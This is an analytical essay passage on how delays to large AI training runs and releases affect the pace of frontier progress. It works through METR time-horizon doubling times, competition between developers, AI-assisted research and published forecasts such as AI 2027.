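If the whole field were six weeks behind, its best public models would have a horizon of about 21 hours instead of 27, which is shorter by a factor of about 1.3. At the old doubling time of 210 days, the factor would have been only 1.15, so a delay of fixed length means more lost progress as the field speeds up.

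A factor of 1.3 is too small to detect in a single measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

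The true effect of a six-week delay at one company is probably smaller than this, because research continues and people waiting for one run can work on something else. Rivals also keep working. If the leading developer is L weeks ahead and loses D weeks, the field's best model is late by L or D, whichever is smaller, because after L weeks a rival reaches the same level. A six-week delay therefore sets the field back two weeks if the lead is two weeks, and the full six if the lead is three months. A delay at a developer that is already behind doesn't set the field back. Meta's Avocado trailed Gemini 3.0 on Meta's own tests, so its delay can't have held back the best model in the field.

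But a late model can also delay the one after it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how a stronger model takes over more of the coding and experiments, so its successor arrives sooner. Suppose researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the current model as they would without AI, and would work twice as fast with a new one. If they get the new model six weeks late, they do nine weeks' worth of work in that time instead of 12. Making up the difference with the new model takes another week and a half, so the successor could be that late even if nothing else changed. A hold on public release has no such effect if staff can use the model in the meantime.

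How much this matters depends on how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses about 80% at Anthropic and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training larger models. If Imas and Garicano are right, a late model slows work on its successor less.

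### How the field speeds up while large runs slip

A delay to one model doesn't necessarily slow the whole field, because many models are in development at once. Anthropic alone finished training three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October, according to The Indian Express. A company with that many models in progress can lose one and still have another within weeks.

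Several developers also compete at the frontier, so a delay at one does not necessarily hold up the field. Suppose four of them each plan to release an equally good model in the same month, and each has a 30% chance of being three months late. If the delays were independent, all four would be late less than 1% of the time. Real delays are not independent, though. In late 2024, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that their next models were falling short. A law like the one Amodei proposes would hold up every American developer at once, making it much harder for one to make up for another's delay.

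When a very large model is delayed, smaller models often take its place. Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash while 3.5 Pro was delayed, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Customers may not notice that a large model is late if a new, smaller one performs as well as the previous large one.

Developers can also keep improving a model they have already pretrained. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's data and noticed that two of Anthropic's unreleased models shared dates with public ones. The user guessed that each pair were versions of the same pretrained model. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on the index. If the guess is right, that is about three weeks of progress without a new pretraining run, at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Post-training can cover a delay of weeks or months, but it can't replace new pretraining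 runs forever.

### Will delays grow or shrink?

One view is that delays will slow the field more as training runs get longer and more expensive. Larger clusters fail more often, and few developers can afford to repeat a run that costs half a billion dollars. Faster progress may also lead to more delays for safety. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. If the company reaches that point before these safeguards are ready, it may have to wait for them.

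The opposing view is that delays will shrink because AI will write and debug so much of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives some of the best evidence for this, estimates that OpenAI's agents went from succeeding at 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Good monitoring is valuable because unnoticed faults waste the most training time, but a developer still needs people to fix much of what the agents find.

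Faster debugging also does not shorten the slowest part of some delays. Suppose a developer spends 10 days diagnosing a fault and 20 days repeating the affected training. If AI makes the diagnosis ten times faster, the delay falls from 30 days to 21, because the chips still need 20 days to repeat the training.

Naam doubts that benchmark trends describe this kind of work at all. He calculates that in real work, AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have under METR's trend.

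On this evidence, AI will probably shorten delays from crashes and bugs first. It will do less for delays from weak results or safety holds, which have been the longest. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the study.

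### How forecasts treat delay

A forecast that extends METR's trend already includes delays, because the trend uses models' actual release dates. It assumes that future delays will be about as long as past ones. If every model arrived three months later, the curve would shift three months later, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time gets longer only if the delays keep growing. If they grew by one month for each year of planned progress, 12 months of planned progress would take 13 months, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 3.9.

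In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compare events with AI 2027, their team's scenario of very rapid progress. They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. They expect slower growth in training computation and in the number of researchers to delay the jump further, before counting any speed-up from AI itself. A single figure for the pace of progress does not distinguish slow development from the holding back of models that were finished on time.

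To include delays explicitly, a forecaster would have to assume how often runs fail or releases slip, how long each delay lasts, and whether it affects one developer or all of them. Whether delays grow matters more than how long they are. To return the doubling time to the 135 days that Greenblatt measured in 2025, delays would have to grow by almost three months for every year of planned progress. A fixed 90-day wait before each release would not accumulate like this if developers kept starting new models on the same schedule and their staff could use each one in the meantime.
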